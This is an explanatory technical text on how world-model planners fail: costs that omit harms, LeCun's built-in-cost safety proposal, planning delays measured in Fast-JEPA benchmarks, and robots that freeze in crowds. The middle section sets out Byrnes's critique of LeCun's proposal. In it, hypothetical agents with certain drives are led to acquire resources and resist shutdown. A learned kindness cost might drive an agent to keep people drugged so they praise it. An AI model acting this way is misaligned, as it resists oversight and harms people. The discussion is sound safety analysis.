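Updating the model also weakens the guarantees described earlier. A conformal bound calibrated on the old model's errors is not guaranteed to hold for the new model's errors. A plan that was admissible before the update may violate a constraint after it, in which case the proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies. The two-model planner of Aswani and colleagues avoids this problem only if the change in the world stays within the error bound of its fixed model.

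### Costs that omit something important

A planner can choose a harmful plan even when its model is perfect. Suppose a delivery robot minimises travel time and must not touch anybody. The fastest route crosses the power cable of a laboratory freezer, and the model correctly predicts that the robot will pull out the plug. The planner takes this route because neither the objective nor the constraint includes the freezer. An uncertainty penalty does not change the plan, since all the models predict the same outcome.

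Planning can also fail because the cost evaluates the wrong predicted step. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* examines planners that optimise the state at the end of the horizon but carry out only the first few actions before replanning. The controller never directly executes the step that the cost evaluates, so a poor result can look like a fault in the model. Vesessook and Yang repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom by evaluating the state at the end of the executed actions instead.

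Yann LeCun has proposed that built-in costs could make much more capable machines safe. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that plans much like an MPC controller. Part of its cost, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and a trainable critic estimates its future values. For a robot, the intrinsic cost would cover problems such as overloads, dangerous temperatures and low energy, as well as basic drives such as standing up. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that all six of the agent's modules should be differentiable, so that it can use gradients in its search.

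LeCun has since stated the safety claim more directly. In slides for a 2024 Harvard talk, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* contrasts this approach with large language models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. In a statement reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he argues that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. A machine designed only to fulfil its goal within its guardrails would have to obey both.

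If a constrained MPC planner rejects every plan that its model predicts will break a constraint, no goal or instruction can make it accept one. Engineers can also read and change an explicit constraint, which is much harder with a tendency spread across a network's weights.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, answers that the hard part is deciding what goes into the cost function. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he first objects that some of the proposed drives work against human control. An agent that avoids pain and low energy, or seeks novelty, has a reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. He thinks removing those drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell,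 create the same incentives.

Byrnes's second objection is that nobody knows how to write a cost for kindness. LeCun's paper describes such a cost only briefly, so Byrnes fills in a possible version. People rate video frames by how well the humans in them seem to be doing, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network inside the cost module. An agent with this cost might keep people drugged so that they praise it. Byrnes claims only that the design gives no strong reason to rule this outcome out, not that it must happen.

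The search makes the problem worse. Both the frozen network and the critic will have to score situations unlike their training data. An agent that can invent new technology has a huge range of plans to choose from, and planning steers it towards those the networks wrongly rate as excellent. This is model exploitation again, but with the error in the cost function instead of the dynamics model.

A commenter on the post replied that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's latent variables, not raw images, which complicates some of these scenarios. Byrnes asked how a fixed cost function could keep its meaning when the latent variables change as the world model learns. The same problem affects any learned constraint when engineers update the encoder it relies on.

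A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, adds an "altruism controller" that reconfigures the agent when its plans turn out less considerate than expected. Its author concedes that this gives no absolute guarantee. The controller could fail, and a robot that can tamper with its own parts could alter even the supposedly immutable cost.

LeCun's argument is strongest on how to enforce constraints, and Byrnes's on how to specify them. Engineers can write down a limit on gripper force, so building it into the planner is better than hoping training will produce it. But they would have to train a "do no harm" constraint from examples, and the planner would follow a faulty version just as strictly. No decisive experiment supports either side. Planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC minimise the distance to a goal image and have none of the drives that LeCun describes.

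For present-day robots, the practical remedy is to test the cost function separately from the model. Engineers can apply the cost function to recordings of real outcomes and check whether it ranks good outcomes above bad ones. They can also show people a plan's predicted outcome before the robot executes it. These tests find only the omissions in the cost function that appear in the recordings or that a reviewer notices.

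### Plans that arrive too late

A vehicle keeps moving while its planner computes. The car 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.2 seconds. If planning takes 0.3 seconds, only 9 metres remain when the plan is ready, which is too few to stop, even though every prediction may have been accurate for the state in which planning started.

Zhang and colleagues designed Fast-JEPA to reduce this delay. It first builds one plan aimed at the goal, using the world model to choose each block of five actions in turn. CEM then tries variations on that plan. For each candidate, Fast-JEPA predicts the final state directly from the observed state and the whole action sequence, whereas the usual method would predict five states in succession, one per block.

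With two rounds of 64 candidates and a final check of the average, the usual method needs 645 predictions, while Fast-JEPA needs 133 and five runs of the network that proposes actions. Changing only how candidates were scored cut planning time from 20.5 to 10.8 milliseconds and left the failure rate almost the same. Removing the initial plan affected Fast-JEPA's failure rate much more, raising it from 4% to 32%.

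Zhang and colleagues then set deadlines that included both planning and movement. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four tasks, with planning times measured on the original versions:

| Planner | Time per plan | Original tasks | Changing conditions | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-JEPA | 11 ms | 3.5% | 26% | 12% |
| INTACT | 26 ms | 4.4% | 44% | 25% |
| INTACT Guarded A | 127 ms | 3.7% | 65% | 41% |
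| Fast-LeWM | 390 ms | 17% | 94% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel | 730 ms | 18% | 98% | 88% |

The deadlines left almost no spare time. On Cube, the limit was 1.25 seconds and each action took 0.05 seconds, so even an instant planner had time for only 25 actions. LeWorldModel took about 0.76 seconds to make its first plan, which left time for nine. INTACT had time for 24 actions and failed in 25% of trials. INTACT Guarded A, which uses the same weights but takes longer to plan, had time for 22 and failed in 73%. Without a deadline, both almost always succeeded on this task.

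Speed explains only part of the results in the table. On Cube, Fast-JEPA and INTACT both had time for 24 actions, but Fast-JEPA failed in only 7% of trials. The 11 milliseconds it saved were less than a quarter of the time one action takes, so its advantage there must come mostly from plans that reach the goal in fewer steps.

A separate test imposed the same delays, up to 0.8 seconds, on every planner regardless of its actual speed. During each delay, the agent finished its previous plan and then repeated the last action. As the delay grew, success fell sharply on Reacher and Cube and more gradually on PushT. Fast-JEPA did better than the other planners at every delay on all four tasks except Cube.

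All these tests were simulated, and none had a safety constraint. Fast-JEPA's shortcut would be less useful with one, because the final state doesn't show whether the robot hit something on the way. Predicting the state at the end of each block for every candidate would again require 645 predictions, though a graphics processor could compute them in parallel. The planner could still miss a collision between two of those states. Fast-JEPA also carries out all 25 actions before it takes a new image, so faster planning alone doesn't give it fast feedback.

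A slower planner can compensate for a known delay by starting from a predicted state. If planning takes 0.3 seconds, the controller predicts where the car will be after the actions it has already committed to, and plans from there. The previous plan must keep the car safe until the new one is ready. The method also needs an upper limit on planning time. Zhang and colleagues note that an average planning time within the limit doesn't guarantee that every search finishes in time.

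### Machines that stop because nothing seems safe

Suppose a robot wants to pass between two people who are walking side by side, their centres 2 metres apart. The robot and each person have a radius of 0.3 metres, so a robot in the middle of the gap has 0.4 metres of clearance on each side. The standard deviation of each person's predicted sideways position is 0.2 metres after one second and 0.28 after two. A 95% margin on each side therefore grows from 0.33 metres after one second, which fits, to 0.47 after two, which is more than the clearance. The planner rejects the gap even if both people keep walking straight ahead.

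In a crowd, the same calculation can rule out every route. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem and argues that better predictions of each person's path would not solve it. In a dense crowd the gaps may be too narrow even with no uncertainty, yet people get through because they make room for one another. A model that predicts each person's path independently of the robot omits the room people would make for it.

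Their remedy was to predict the motion of the robot and the people jointly, with a model in which they all tend to avoid collisions. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) later tested the idea in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The method depends on people giving way, which someone looking at a phone may not do.

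Caution can cause problems even when the robot isn't in a crowd. UNISafe's unfinished attempts at pulling out a block only wasted time, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger, and a drone uses energy to hover. Standing still forms an invariant set only if nothing else can hit the machine and it can stay there indefinitely.

When no plan is acceptable, designers can prepare a fallback controller, call a person or let the model learn:

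| Response | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | Acts immediately and can have a proof for a known model | Fails if its idea of safety is wrong for the place, as with braking on a crossing |
| Handover to a person | Can bring in knowledge that the model and cost lack | Takes time, and the machine needs a safe action meanwhile |
| Online model update | Can make later plans less cautious or more accurate | Supplies no action now and needs informative data |

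Handing control to a human works poorly in an emergency. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 50 metres in that time. Handover works much better when the machine can wait safely, as when a delivery robot is stuck in a corridor. But one cause can stop many machines at once. If an operator oversees 20 robots and each needs two minutes of help an hour, the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If snow triples the need for help, the operator has two hours of work to do every hour.

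Updating the model online may not get a frozen robot moving either. If the robot is uncertain how people will respond to its movement, standing still gives it no examples of their responses. Moving forward slowly would provide some, and people might make room, but a planner with a strict constraint may reject that movement for the same reason it stopped the robot.

A fallback controller is therefore the only one of the three that can handle the first few seconds, and designers have to choose one that suits the setting. A car might continue slowly to the hard shoulder instead of braking in its lane, and a drone might land at the nearest clear spot. The planner must keep that option open at every step, so it has to treat the hard shoulder or the landing spot as part of the terminal set. This also makes the machine more cautious in ordinary operation, because a car, for example, can no longer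 enter a stretch of road with nowhere to pull over unless it can get through.
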